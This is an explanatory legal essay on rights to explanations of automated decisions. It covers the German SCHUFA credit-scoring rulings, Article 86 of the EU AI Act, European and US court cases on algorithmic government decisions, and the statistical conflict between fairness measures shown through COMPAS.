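| Facts shared with Eva | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 70 |
| Missed payment | 62 |
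| Recent move | 65 |
| Short time with bank | 65 |
| Missed payment and recent move | 61 |
| Missed payment and short time with bank | 61 |
| Recent move and short time with bank | 50 |
| All three | 47 |

One method gives each fact to a typical applicant and records how many points the applicant loses. Another changes each fact in Eva's file and records how many points she gains. A third adds the facts one at a time in each of the six possible orders and averages the loss that each fact causes. This average is called the fact's Shapley value.

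| Fact | Given to a typical applicant | Changed in Eva's file | Average over every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Recent move | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| Short time with bank | 5 | 14 | 9 |

The missed payment is the most important fact by the first method and the least important by the other two. All three results are correct because the methods measure different things. If the agency names the missed payment as the main reason, Eva may spend months getting it removed and still be refused with a score of 50. Changing either of the other facts would raise her score to 61, which is enough.

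The Court's suggestion about different data gives the agency a good legal reason to use the second method, but that method still misses the principle the model applied. A recent move and a short time with a bank each take off five points on their own, but together they take off 20. An agency that wrote "we treat a recent move much more seriously when the customer is also new to their bank" would come closer to what the judgment requires than one that sent any of the three rankings.

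Explanations can also disagree because one of them is wrong. Some methods build a simpler model that imitates the complicated one and then explain the imitation. In the withdrawn 2022 circular, the CFPB warned that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model. It added that lenders must be able to validate these explanations, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. If the imitation predicts that Eva would score 62 without the missed payment, but the real model gives her 50, the agency's letter to Eva would be concise and intelligible but false.

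Anyone with access to the model can catch this error by deleting the missed payment and running the model again. Eva does not have access, and the Court did not adopt the Advocate General's view that she should be able to verify what the agency tells her. The agency could run the check itself before it sends each letter and keep the result for a regulator to inspect. This would take little effort, but the judgment does not expressly require it.

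Sometimes no method will produce an explanation that is both accurate and intelligible. The Court allowed no exception for complexity, so an agency in that position would have to use a simpler model or risk breaking the law.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* creates a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk AI systems listed in the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it campaigned for this right, and argues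 that people cannot challenge errors or discrimination when they don't know why a system decided against them.

Article 86 of the AI Act, which creates this right, does not use the word "solely". If a recruiter carefully considers both an applicant's CV and the software's ranking before rejecting her, the human involvement probably takes the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but she can still ask for an explanation under Article 86. The EU right resembles the American one in this respect, though it covers jobs and other fields as well as credit.

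It may require less detail about the software. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, which may not know how the system works. An employer might tell an applicant, "The software ranked you 140th of 200 applicants, and we interviewed the top 20." This describes the software's role accurately but does not explain why she came 140th. It is not settled whether the "main elements of the decision" include the reasons for the ranking. If they don't, the applicant would face the same gap that the Court of Justice closed for credit scores in SCHUFA.

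A court in Sofia has asked the CJEU to interpret Article 86 of the AI Act. In case C-806/24, a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer argued that the article covered the company's automatic calculation of his fees, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists the Sofia court's 17 questions, including whether a customer may learn which algorithm calculates the invoices and whether a court may demand the source code.

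The dispute is a poor test of the article, which applies only to listed high-risk systems, because a program that adds up phone bills is unlikely to be one. Many of the questions also concern fees for ending a contract early. The Sofia court sent a second reference involving the same parties in July 2025. The Court of Justice dismissed it that December as manifestly inadmissible because the Sofia court had supplied too little information, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026).

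In another reference from Sofia, still pending in August 2026, the judges asked more directly how much explanation Article 86 requires. A court expert in a dispute between two insurers had used software to help produce a report. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists ten questions, including whether the expert must fully explain the algorithm or need only have checked the output against professional experience. The judges also asked whether they may seek an interpretation of provisions that do not yet apply, so the Court of Justice may never reach the questions about explanation.

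EU Law Radar expects the Court to look for a compromise, since a duty to disclose the whole algorithm would make proprietary software practically unusable in court. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment reached such a compromise, but for CK, a phone customer who needed a short answer in plain language. A judge assisted by an expert can use a formula that would have meant nothing to CK. A "meaningful" explanation may therefore need far more technical detail when it is written for a court than when it is written for a customer.

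## Who must prove what, and what may stay secret

Before a customer can demand an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, someone has to establish that an automated decision affected her. When a lender uses a credit score, that depends on whether it "draws strongly" on the score, and the evidence is usually in the lender's files. If the court can't tell whether the lender did, the party with the burden of proof loses.

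Suppose a bank refuses 100 loan applicants soon after receiving their credit scores. The score was decisive in 70 cases, but nobody can prove which ones. The wording of the legal test can stay the same, but the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the applicants bear it, none of them gets an explanation, although 70 should. If the credit agency bears it, all 100 get one, including 30 who should not.

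Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) allocated this burden on 21 October 2026, in the four SCHUFA cases that it sent back to Dresden. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that the four judgments, I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25, use almost identical reasoning and differ only in their facts, such as the scores and the banks that requested them.

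### What SCHUFA sent and what Dresden ordered

The claimant in the first case received a letter from SCHUFA dated 4 October 2023. According to *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), the letter listed every score that SCHUFA had sent to businesses about him in the previous twelve months. For each score, it gave a rating level, the probability that he would meet his obligations, and a risk rating from "++" to "–" for each type of data. The data types included past payment defaults, recent credit activity and the length of his credit history. The letter also gave a "base score" of 20.22%.

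One claimant could not tell from the letter he received how SCHUFA had arrived at the figures. The probabilities SCHUFA sent to one bank ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain why. He sued for an explanation. The claimants also wanted SCHUFA to pay their legal costs from before the case went to court (Schebitz 2026, *SCHUFA-Auskunft*).

The regional court in Chemnitz rejected his request for an explanation. On appeal, in October 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weighting of the criteria that most influenced his score and to explain the score's *Aussagekraft*, roughly how informative it is. SCHUFA did not have to hand over the algorithm.

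The Dresden judges thought it irrelevant whether the score had affected him, and the Federal Court of Justice set their order aside mainly for that reason. It agreed that calculating a score can be an automated decision even before SCHUFA sends the score to anyone. But it held that a score significantly affects a person only if a business relies decisively on it in deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract. The Dresden court must now examine whether a business did so for each score. The claimant doesn't have to show that the automated decision was unlawful, because the right to an explanation also covers lawful decisions.

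### The presumption of reliance

The claimant has to prove that the business relied on the score, but he can rarely see how a bank reaches its decisions. SCHUFA may not know either, and the bank doesn't have SCHUFA's method. The judges feared that the right would be worthless if each party could say that another had the missing information. EU law requires national courts to make EU rights enforceable in practice, so the judges made it easier for the claimant to prove this reliance.

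Under the new test, the claimant must show that SCHUFA sent his score to a business and that an adverse decision followed soon afterwards. The decision can concern a contract he wanted or one he already had, so a cut to an existing overdraft limit would count. It can also come from a company affiliated with the one that received the score, as when a shop's payment subsidiary requests the score and the shop then refuses to let him pay by invoice. If the claimant shows both things, the court presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA undermines that presumption.

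The higher regional courts in Berlin, Brandenburg, Hamm, Munich, Nuremberg and Stuttgart had asked for more. In July 2025, for instance, OLG München (2025) required a claimant who wanted to stop automated scoring to show specifically that a business's decision about him had rested at least decisively on the score. Usually only someone inside the business could know that.

The Federal Court of Justice also rejected the argument based on banks' duty under the German Banking Act to assess creditworthiness themselves, because that duty does not establish how much weight the score has in practice. The court's reasoning is convincing, since a bank could treat buying the score as the main part of its assessment.

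The timing is still weak evidence that a score caused a refusal. In OQ's case, TeamBank requested a SCHUFA score for every application, so every refusal followed a score, including any refusal of an applicant with no income. The conditions Pfitzer reports also don't include how good the score was, so on their face they would raise the presumption even for an applicant with an excellent score.

A better justification is that SCHUFA can obtain the evidence more easily, and that a mistake in the applicant's favour does less harm. SCHUFA would have to explain a score that didn't matter, whereas an applicant wrongly denied the presumption couldn't find out what went wrong with a score that did. This argument would be weaker if courts used the same presumption to ban scores under Article 22 or to award damages. The presumption doesn't establish that the claimant suffered harm, for example. In an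 earlier case about an unlawful negative report to SCHUFA, the Bundesgerichtshof (2025) put the burden of proving non-material damage on the person affected.

### How SCHUFA could answer

SCHUFA's best answer would be a document from the bank. It might show that the bank refuses everyone who earns less than €1,500 a month and that the applicant earned €1,200, or that an employee rejected the application before the score arrived. If the score was excellent, SCHUFA could point to the score itself. A general statement that the bank considers many factors would probably not help much, because it has the same weakness as the argument from the Banking Act.

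How strong SCHUFA's evidence must be is less clear. The lawyer Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, describes the presumption as reversing the burden of proof. On that view, SCHUFA must prove that the score was not decisive, and it loses if the judges remain unsure. Pfitzer writes that SCHUFA must "shake" the presumption (*erschüttern*). In German civil procedure, that normally means proving facts that make another explanation seriously possible. The claimant then has to prove his case without the presumption.

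Suppose the bank's file records a poor score and an income €50 below the bank's usual guideline, but not which mattered more. If the burden of proof has been reversed, SCHUFA loses. If SCHUFA only has to cast doubt on the presumption, it may well win, because the applicant has no further evidence.

### What SCHUFA must explain

If the score was decisive, the 2023 letters were not enough. The Federal Court of Justice requires SCHUFA to explain the criteria behind each rating and how it weighs the types of data. SCHUFA must also explain obviously puzzling results, such as the range from 2.13% to 22.43% at one bank.

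An adequate letter, with invented details, might therefore read: "We rated your credit activity '–' because you applied for four credit cards in a year. That activity counted about twice as much as the length of your credit history. Your two scores differ because you missed a payment between them." This letter would cover all three points. It would also give the claimant more information than the Court of Justice expressly required in CK's case, since the court's answer did not include weights.

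SCHUFA still doesn't have to supply a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. According to Nicolas, the Dresden court must decide how much detail to require. SCHUFA therefore doesn't know yet whether "about twice as much" is precise enough or whether it must give percentages.

SCHUFA had more success keeping its calculation method secret in 2014, before the GDPR. In a claim by someone who had been unable to get a car loan, the Federal Court of Justice accepted that the method deserved protection as a trade secret, according to BIIA's *German Supreme Court Credit Scoring Methods Can Be Protected as Trade Secrets*.

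In the 2026 cases, SCHUFA again argued that explaining its weighting would reveal a protected algorithm. The judges followed the Court of Justice and rejected this as a general objection, because a court or regulator must weigh even a real trade secret against the claimant's interest. In April 2025, LG Bayreuth had already ordered SCHUFA to explain which data affected a score and how much weight each carried, despite SCHUFA's claim of secrecy.

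SCHUFA can still argue that a particular detail should stay secret, but it would have to identify that detail and show it to the judges. It might persuade a court to withhold the exact boundaries of its statistical groups, because a competitor could copy them and the claimant doesn't need them to understand his score. It would have a much weaker case for hiding the fact that missed payments counted most.

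### The base score and the vague requests

SCHUFA told the courts that it calculates the base score only to inform the person concerned and doesn't send it to businesses. If the Dresden court accepts this, no business can have relied on a base score from SCHUFA, so the claimant has no right to an explanation of it. It would be awkward if SCHUFA did not have to explain the one score it produces specifically for consumers. It could also be unfair in some cases. A landlord might ask to see the claimant's letter and turn him down because of the 20.22%. The landlord would have relied on the base score, but the claimant would have supplied it himself.

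The judges also found two of the claimant's requests too vague. He had asked for the criteria that influenced his score "most strongly", which could mean the top two or the top ten. If a court ordered SCHUFA to disclose them, the parties could argue about whether it had complied, much as CK and the City of Vienna did over her "meaningful" information. The claimant may now reword the request, for example by asking for the relative weight of every data type in the score sent to a named bank on a named date.

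Even a reworded request about *Aussagekraft* won't fully succeed, because the judges held that the GDPR gives no right to information about whether a scoring model is scientifically sound. SCHUFA might therefore have to explain exactly how it reached 2.13% without giving any evidence that people with that score usually fail to pay.

### One claim from refusal to disclosure

Suppose the claimant tells the Dresden court that a bank refused him a €4,000 loan on 12 May 2023, three days after SCHUFA sent the bank the 2.13% figure. The loan and the dates are invented, but the steps follow the ruling.

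| Point to establish | Who bears the burden | Likely evidence | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA sent the bank a score | The claimant | SCHUFA's letter, which lists the scores it sent and their dates | The claim fails |
| The bank decided against him | The claimant | The bank's refusal | The claim fails |
| The refusal came soon after the score | The claimant | The two dates | He gets no presumption and must prove reliance directly |
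| Something other than the score may have been decisive | SCHUFA | The bank's file | The court accepts that the score was decisive |
| The score was decisive after all, if SCHUFA shakes the presumption | The claimant | The bank's file or an employee's testimony | The claim fails |
| A detail of the explanation should stay secret | SCHUFA, which must identify the detail for the court | Internal documents about the method | SCHUFA must include the detail if the explanation requires it |

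The claimant can prove the first three points with two documents he probably already has. Under the Munich court's stricter approach, he would have started with the fifth row, where he needs the bank's help. He is also better placed than the man in the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's mail-order case. This presumption would not have helped that man, because nobody had established that any decision had been made about him.

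Even if the claimant wins on every point, SCHUFA only has to send him the explanation, not the formula. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* questions whether the Court of Justice helped consumers by setting that limit. An expert could have used the formula to check SCHUFA's explanation.

### Who won?

SCHUFA celebrated the result in a press release. It had won all four appeals and, for now, doesn't have to give the claimants any more information (Hesse, 2026, *SCHUFA vor Gericht*). It also avoided the broader rule from Dresden, which would have let people learn the main weights without showing that a score had harmed them.

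The rulings presume that a score led to the refusal that followed it. Hubrig thinks this solves a problem that the Court of Justice had left to rejected customers, who could not prove what happened inside a bank. But she objects that people get the explanation only after they have lost the loan or the flat, which turns a right to control their own data into a way of limiting the damage.

Her objection is strongest for someone planning a large purchase. A couple who want to apply for a mortgage next year can already ask SCHUFA for their data and correct any errors. But they can't find out whether closing a credit card would help more than waiting six months, unless a business has already turned them down. The Federal Court of Justice had some basis for this limit. The EU Court of Justice had tied a score's status to a lender's reliance on it, and a score that no lender has used fits that definition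 badly.

Both sides describe the result fairly, because they compare it with different things. Consumers did worse than under the Dresden judgment but much better than under the six other courts' approach. The rulings are a clear improvement for an applicant in Munich whom a bank has just refused.

The presumption doesn't depend on a particular formula, so a rejected applicant could rely on it in a dispute over SCHUFA's new score too. Some observers paid little attention because the cases concerned an outdated score. Huertas reports in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that SCHUFA replaced its scoring method on 17 March 2026, and Nicolas reports that the new score has twelve published criteria. A new German provision on scoring took effect on 20 November.

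### Can an outsider apply the test?

German judges should now agree more often about whether a claimant has shown enough at the outset, because they can compare the dates of the score and the refusal instead of guessing at a bank's reasoning. A gap of three days is surely short enough and a year probably isn't, but judges may still disagree about seven weeks. A fixed limit would not suit every case, because a mortgage application can take that long while an online shop decides in seconds.

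The evidence is also much easier for applicants to get. Under the strict approach, an applicant needed proof of the bank's reasons. She now needs a refusal and a list of transmitted scores, which SCHUFA can supply. SCHUFA now faces the difficulty, because to rebut her case it needs records from a bank that may not want to get involved.

Even before the Dresden court rules again, SCHUFA's system should save the data, ratings and weights behind each score it sends to a business, since any score might precede a refusal. It should also save the reason for any large change since the last score. A bank should record the reason for each refusal when it happens, because a reason written down before the dispute is better evidence than one an employee recalls three years later. It is not yet clear how precisely the letter to the customer must state the weights.

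## The reasons public authorities owe for automated decisions

A customer who wants SCHUFA to explain a score must first show that Article 22 of the GDPR applies. People who challenge a public authority often have less to prove at first. Long before AI regulation, most democracies required authorities to give reasons, let people answer the case against them and stay within their legal powers. Courts have used these duties to demand explanations of software, but they disagree about how much an authority must reveal.

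### Enough information to contest a decision

*Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), a ruling by the Dutch Council of State (Raad van State), concerned permits for six livestock farms whose nitrogen emissions would settle on protected peat bogs. Authorities had to use a program called AERIUS to calculate these deposits. The permits also relied on a national programme that predicted a fall in nitrogen pollution and allocated part of that expected fall to new farms, roads and houses. A conservation group objected that outsiders could hardly find out how the government had made its predictions.

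EU nature law allowed a permit only if it was certain that the project would not harm the site. The judges held that objectors could not check this if the partly automated decisions were a "black box" to them, which would also make the two sides unequal in court. The ministers responsible therefore had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the system in full, in good time and without being asked. Objectors or their experts had to be able to assess and dispute this material, and judges had to be able to use it to review the permits.

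The court applied its test and found that the government had not adequately explained its forecast or its safety margin. More than four-fifths of the fall predicted by 2030 was due to come from policies outside the programme. But ammonia levels in the air had not fallen since 2000, even though emissions had, and the government's documents did not show how the forecast allowed for this. The government also claimed a safety margin because it had assumed economic growth of 2.5% a year, but the programme never stated what growth it really expected, so nobody could tell how big the margin was.

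These examples make the test fairly easy to apply because they show what kinds of explanation can be missing. They also show that source code can leave out the reasons behind a decision, since a programmer could have read every line of AERIUS without learning why the ministers expected pollution to keep falling. The Council of State struck down the nitrogen programme in 2019 on other grounds, but the disclosure test remained in place. The Dutch Supreme Court had already applied the same reasoning in August 2018 to software that values homes for tax.

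Italian judges developed a similar duty in disputes over teaching posts. Judgment no. 2270 (2019) of the Consiglio di Stato (Council of State) concerned teachers who complained that the education ministry's software had sent them to distant provinces while lower-ranked colleagues got the places they wanted. The court did not object to using software for such a large allocation, but it treated the algorithm as an administrative rule, which citizens must be able to know and judges must be able to review. The ministry had to disclose who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, how it set priorities and which data it used. It also had to translate the formula into the legal rule behind it. The court held that the procedure was unlawful for the sole reason that nobody could understand how the software had allocated the posts.

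The Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019) set out three principles. Under the principle of knowability, people can learn that an automated process exists and receive meaningful information about its logic. The principle of non-exclusive reliance, as AteneoWeb's *Algoritmi in ambito amministrativo* explains, restates the limit on solely automated decisions, so a person must be able to check and overrule the result. Under the principle of non-discrimination, authorities should use suitable statistical methods, correct the causes of inaccurate data and minimise errors.

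The court drew much of its reasoning from the GDPR, but the ministry lost because it had not met an older duty to show that it had acted lawfully. It had assumed that whatever the algorithm did was legal. The judges also refused to let software suppliers claim confidentiality, because a company that supplies tools for public decisions accepts the transparency those decisions require.

Knowability is the most developed of the three principles, because the ministry's failure to explain its software decided both cases. For the other two, the court did not say how much checking is enough or which statistical methods are suitable. Carloni's *I principi della legalità algoritmica* places the three principles in a second phase of the case law, after disputes about whether authorities could use algorithms at all for discretionary decisions. Italy's 2025 AI law now requires public authorities to let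 people know how their AI works and keeps a person responsible for each decision.

### When the authority wants secrecy

A Dutch system called SyRI combined government records to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It could use 17 categories of data, including work, housing and tax records. If the system and a later human check marked someone as worth investigating, the ministry could send a risk report to the authorities involved and keep it for up to two years. The law did not require anyone to tell the person about the report.

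Privacy groups and a trade union federation challenged the law. The State said that SyRI used a simple decision tree, which gave points for each risk indicator and flagged people above a cut-off. But it kept the indicators secret, arguing that people who knew them would change their behaviour to avoid them. In *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020), the Hague District Court replied that it could not tell whether the State's description was correct.

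The judges relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. They accepted that fighting fraud was important enough to justify some intrusion. But the law was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", so they could not establish that the intrusion was proportionate. They were also concerned about hidden bias, since the State had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The human check did not change the outcome, because how officials made the final selection was also secret. The court held that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect, and did not decide whether the system also breached the GDPR.

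The judgment is less clear about what would have made SyRI lawful. The judges wrote that the law needed to provide either insight into the risk model or other safeguards to compensate for its absence. They also criticised the amount of data involved and the lack of an independent review before each project, and they considered all these faults together. A future government could therefore argue that a secret model is acceptable if an independent body inspects it first, which the judges neither accepted nor ruled out.

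The Spanish Supreme Court went further on disclosure in September 2025, in a case about BOSCO, a program that electricity companies use to check whether a household qualifies for a discount on its bills. Civio, a Spanish transparency organisation, believed that the program was denying the discount to eligible people, and asked the government for its source code. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two lower courts agreed.

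The Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio the code. It based the ruling on the public's right to access government information, which the Spanish constitution protects, so Civio did not need to show that BOSCO had refused it anything. The judges accepted that intellectual property and security can limit this right, but said courts must weigh them against the public interest in checking a program that decides who gets a social benefit. They added that outside scrutiny of code can make it safer by exposing weaknesses.

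The State's argument for keeping SyRI's workings secret would have been weak for BOSCO. If a fraud detector looks for unusually low water use, a cheat who knows this can leave a tap running. But the conditions for the electricity discount, such as being a large family, are already public. BOSCO's code should only apply them, so disclosing it should give households no new way to cheat. The result of the balancing test is therefore fairly predictable for software that applies published rules, but much harder to predict for a fraud detector, whose rules are kept secret to prevent evasion.

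### Software that changes its own rules

In 2018 the French parliament gave public authorities more power to make decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. Opponents argued that officials would stop using their own judgment, and that nobody could know which rules a self-learning system had applied. The Conseil constitutionnel (2018), the French Constitutional Council, upheld the law because it contained several safeguards. The authority must state in each decision that an algorithm produced it, and must disclose the algorithm's main characteristics on request. The algorithm may not use sensitive data, and the person can appeal within the administration, which must then decide without relying only on the algorithm.

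The council drew two further limits from these safeguards. If an authority can't disclose how an algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not base decisions on that algorithm alone. Nor may it rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules "sans le contrôle et la validation" (without the control and validation) of the authority. The authority must understand the system well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in intelligible form, how the system handled their case. *Amendement n° CL237* (Forteza, 2018) had added this new wording to the bill in January 2018.

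Suppose a benefits office uses a model that adjusts its weights every night. The office can't let the model decide alone, because within days it may be applying rules that nobody there has seen. If the office instead freezes the model, tests a new version each month and approves it before use, it has a good case that it controls and validates the model. But the ruling does not say how thorough the approval must be, which leaves unclear whether a manager could approve each version after reading only a one-page summary.

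The duty to explain also restricts some systems that don't revise themselves. The office can't use a large neural network alone if nobody can explain its results in detail, even if the network never changes after its launch. The French rule is therefore stricter than a ban on self-learning systems, which is how it is usually summarized. An Italian judgment from 2021, quoted in Benelli (2025), also distinguishes between fixed and learning software. It describes a traditional algorithm as applying preset parameters, and artificial intelligence as constantly working out new criteria.

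French law is also unusually precise about what an explanation must contain. A 2017 decree, summarised in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, requires authorities to disclose how the algorithm contributed to the decision, the data used and their sources, the operations performed, and the parameters applied to the person's situation, with any weights. Officials and applicants can check an explanation against this list to see whether anything is missing.

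The limits on secret and self-revising software apply only if the algorithm decides alone. In 2020, a students' union challenged a law that let universities keep the details of their admissions algorithms confidential. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) explains that the council let universities keep the algorithms confidential because admissions panels made the final decisions. It upheld the law with the reservation that, once admissions were over, universities had to publish the criteria they had used and how far they had relied on algorithms.

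### Secret scores and due process

In the United States, people who challenge a government's secret score often rely on the constitutional right to due process, which requires a fair procedure before the state takes away someone's liberty or property. Judges can apply this right differently, as two cases show.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The program rated Loomis a high risk, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the program's developer kept secret how it weighted the factors.

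In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he could check the answers and criminal record used to calculate his risk score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing the score must also carry written warnings, including that the weighting is secret, that the score reflects the behaviour of groups, and that some studies suggest it treats minority offenders unfairly. Statisticians dispute that last claim.

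This is a weak test. Loomis could have spotted an arrest that wasn't his, but not a formula that gave each arrest twice its proper weight. A judge learns from the warnings that the score might be wrong, but nobody can use them to find out whether it is. A judge influenced by the score can still write independent reasons, perhaps without noticing the influence.

Houston's school district scored teachers by how much their pupils' test results improved, and treated low scores as grounds for ending contracts. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with secret software. The district did not verify the scores, and the teachers could not reproduce them. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial. He noted that a typing mistake or a coding error could make a score wrong. Correcting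 one teacher's score might change other teachers' scores, so the district did not promptly correct mistakes even when it knew of them.

The judge did not order SAS to reveal its software. He wrote that if a secret algorithm makes a fair procedure impossible, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret intact. The French rule similarly lets a supplier keep its secret, but the authority may then have to stop using the software. The judge rejected the teachers' separate claim that the scores were too irrational to use. His reasoning might therefore allow a district to dismiss teachers over a rather poor measure, as long as the teachers can check it.

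In October 2017, before the case went to trial, the district settled and agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores remained unverifiable. The ruling therefore did not establish that the district had broken the law. It offers a persuasive argument for later cases but no binding test.

### What different disclosures can reveal

Suppose a town offers a flat to anyone with at least 65 points, and gives five points for each child. Amira has three children and 51 points for everything else, so she should score 66. The software gives her 61, and the town refuses her. Either an official recorded only two children or the program never counts more than two.

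A list of the data would show Amira that a child was missing from her record, but not that the program had a fault. A programmer could find the fault in the source code, but the code contains nothing about her family. A plain statement that "larger families get priority" would reveal neither mistake. If the town gives her the points rule, her data and her total, she can do the sum herself and discover that something is wrong in either case.

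She still couldn't tell whether five points per child is a sensible number. If the town chose it after a survey that left out families in temporary housing, she would need to see the survey to find that out. An explanation that is complete for one purpose can be useless for another. The courts were looking for different mistakes, which is partly why they asked for different things.

| Case | Legal basis | What the court required | How it treated the code or model |
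|---|---|---|---|
| AERIUS, 2017 | EU nature law and equality between the parties in court | Choices, data and assumptions, published without a request | The test did not specifically require source code |
| SyRI, 2020 | The right to private life | Insight into the risk model, or safeguards to compensate | Refused to order disclosure of the model |
| Italian teachers, 2019 | Transparency and legality of public decisions | The algorithm's design, priorities and data, with the formula in plain terms | Rejected suppliers' claims to confidentiality |
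| French Constitutional Council, 2018 | Constitutional guarantees of rights | A detailed, intelligible account of the person's case | A judge may demand the algorithm's characteristics |
| BOSCO, 2025 | Access to public information | The source code | Ordered disclosure |
| Loomis, 2016 | Due process | Accurate inputs, warnings and independent reasons | Allowed the weights to stay secret |
| Houston teachers, 2017 | Due process | A real chance to check the score, if the claim succeeded at trial | Left the trade secret intact |

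The French checklist would help Amira most, because it would give her the data and weights used in her own case. An organisation like Civio would get more from the source code. If the program never counts a third child, it has probably refused many families, and one programmer reading the code could find the fault for all of them. Under Loomis, Amira could only check whether the town had recorded three children.

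### Why similar facts led to different answers

Loomis and the Houston teachers both challenged secret commercial scores under the same constitutional guarantee. Loomis had more to lose, since his sentence took away his liberty, yet he received less explanation. The best legal distinction between the cases is the part each score played. The Wisconsin judges accepted that the trial judge would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, while the Houston scores could lead to a teacher losing her job. Here too, courts have to judge how heavily someone relied on a score, as they do when a bank "draws strongly" on one.

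That distinction is only part of the explanation. The Houston judge asked whether the calculation could contain a mistake, while the Wisconsin court was largely satisfied that Loomis could check the inputs. The Houston approach is better on this point, because correct inputs don't guarantee a correct result. If the Wisconsin court had taken the same approach, the state might have had to let an expert test COMPAS or stop using it at sentencing.

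The courts also answered different requests. The Hague judges had to assess a whole law, so the State's failure to show how SyRI worked counted against the law. They refused to order disclosure of the model, partly because the claimants could seek it through the administrative courts. A Dutch resident whom SyRI had flagged would therefore still not have known why. The Spanish judges only had to decide whether Civio could have BOSCO's code, and did not rule on whether BOSCO had wrongly refused anyone. A household that BOSCO refuses still has to challenge the refusal separately, but it can now use the code as evidence.

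## How judges and regulators apply fairness

With BOSCO's source code, Civio can work out how the program treats each kind of household, but it still needs a standard of fairness to judge whether that treatment is acceptable. Article 5 of the GDPR requires controllers to process personal data "fairly", and discrimination law forbids some differences between groups. Statisticians have defined fairness in several exact ways, but a program usually can't satisfy all of these definitions at once, and courts seldom say which one it must satisfy.

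### Three measures that conflict

Suppose a lender refuses every applicant whom its software marks as high risk. Selection-rate parity holds if the lender refuses the same share of each group. Equal error rates hold if, in each group, it refuses the same share of reliable borrowers (the false positive rate) and accepts the same share of people who will default (the false negative rate). Calibration holds if applicants with the same score have the same chance of default, whichever group they belong to.

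If the software gives only two results, high risk and low risk, calibration implies that the same share of high-risk applicants would default in each group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this predictive parity and uses one equation to show why it conflicts with equal error rates:

*FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)*

*FPR* and *FNR* are the false positive and false negative rates. *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who would default. *PPV* is the positive predictive value, the share of those marked high risk who would default.

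The equation comes from counting people. In a group of *N* applicants, *pN* would default, and the software catches *pN(1 − FNR)* of them. For each defaulter it catches, it wrongly marks *(1 − PPV)/PPV* reliable borrowers. Dividing the number of wrongly marked borrowers by the *(1 − p)N* reliable ones gives the false positive rate.

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In this invented example, half of Group A and a fifth of Group B would default.

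| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters marked high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Reliable borrowers marked high risk | 100 | 40 |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500, or 20% | 40 of 800, or 5% |
| Refused | 50% | 20% |

The high-risk mark indicates the same chance of default in both groups, but a reliable borrower in Group A is four times as likely to get it. The lender could raise Group B's false positive rate to 20% by refusing another 120 reliable borrowers, but then only 160 of the 320 people marked in Group B would default. To equalise refusals, the lender would have to refuse 500 people from Group B, at least 300 of whom would have repaid. The conflict disappears only if the two groups default at the same rate or the software never marks a reliable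 borrower.

### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became famous through COMPAS, the program that rated Eric Loomis a high risk. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), published by the American news organisation ProPublica, compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with what defendants did over the next two years. When COMPAS predicted that someone would reoffend, it was right at roughly the same rate for white defendants (59%) and black defendants (63%). But among people who did not reoffend, it had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as more than a low risk.

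Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, answered that the program satisfied predictive parity, meaning that black and white defendants rated high risk were about equally likely to reoffend. Chouldechova found that both sides were right about the numbers. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a program with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates. If its high-risk ratings had been equally accurate for both groups and it had missed the same share of reoffenders in each, the difference in reoffending alone would have made the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. In ProPublica's figures, it was about 1.9 times, partly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones.

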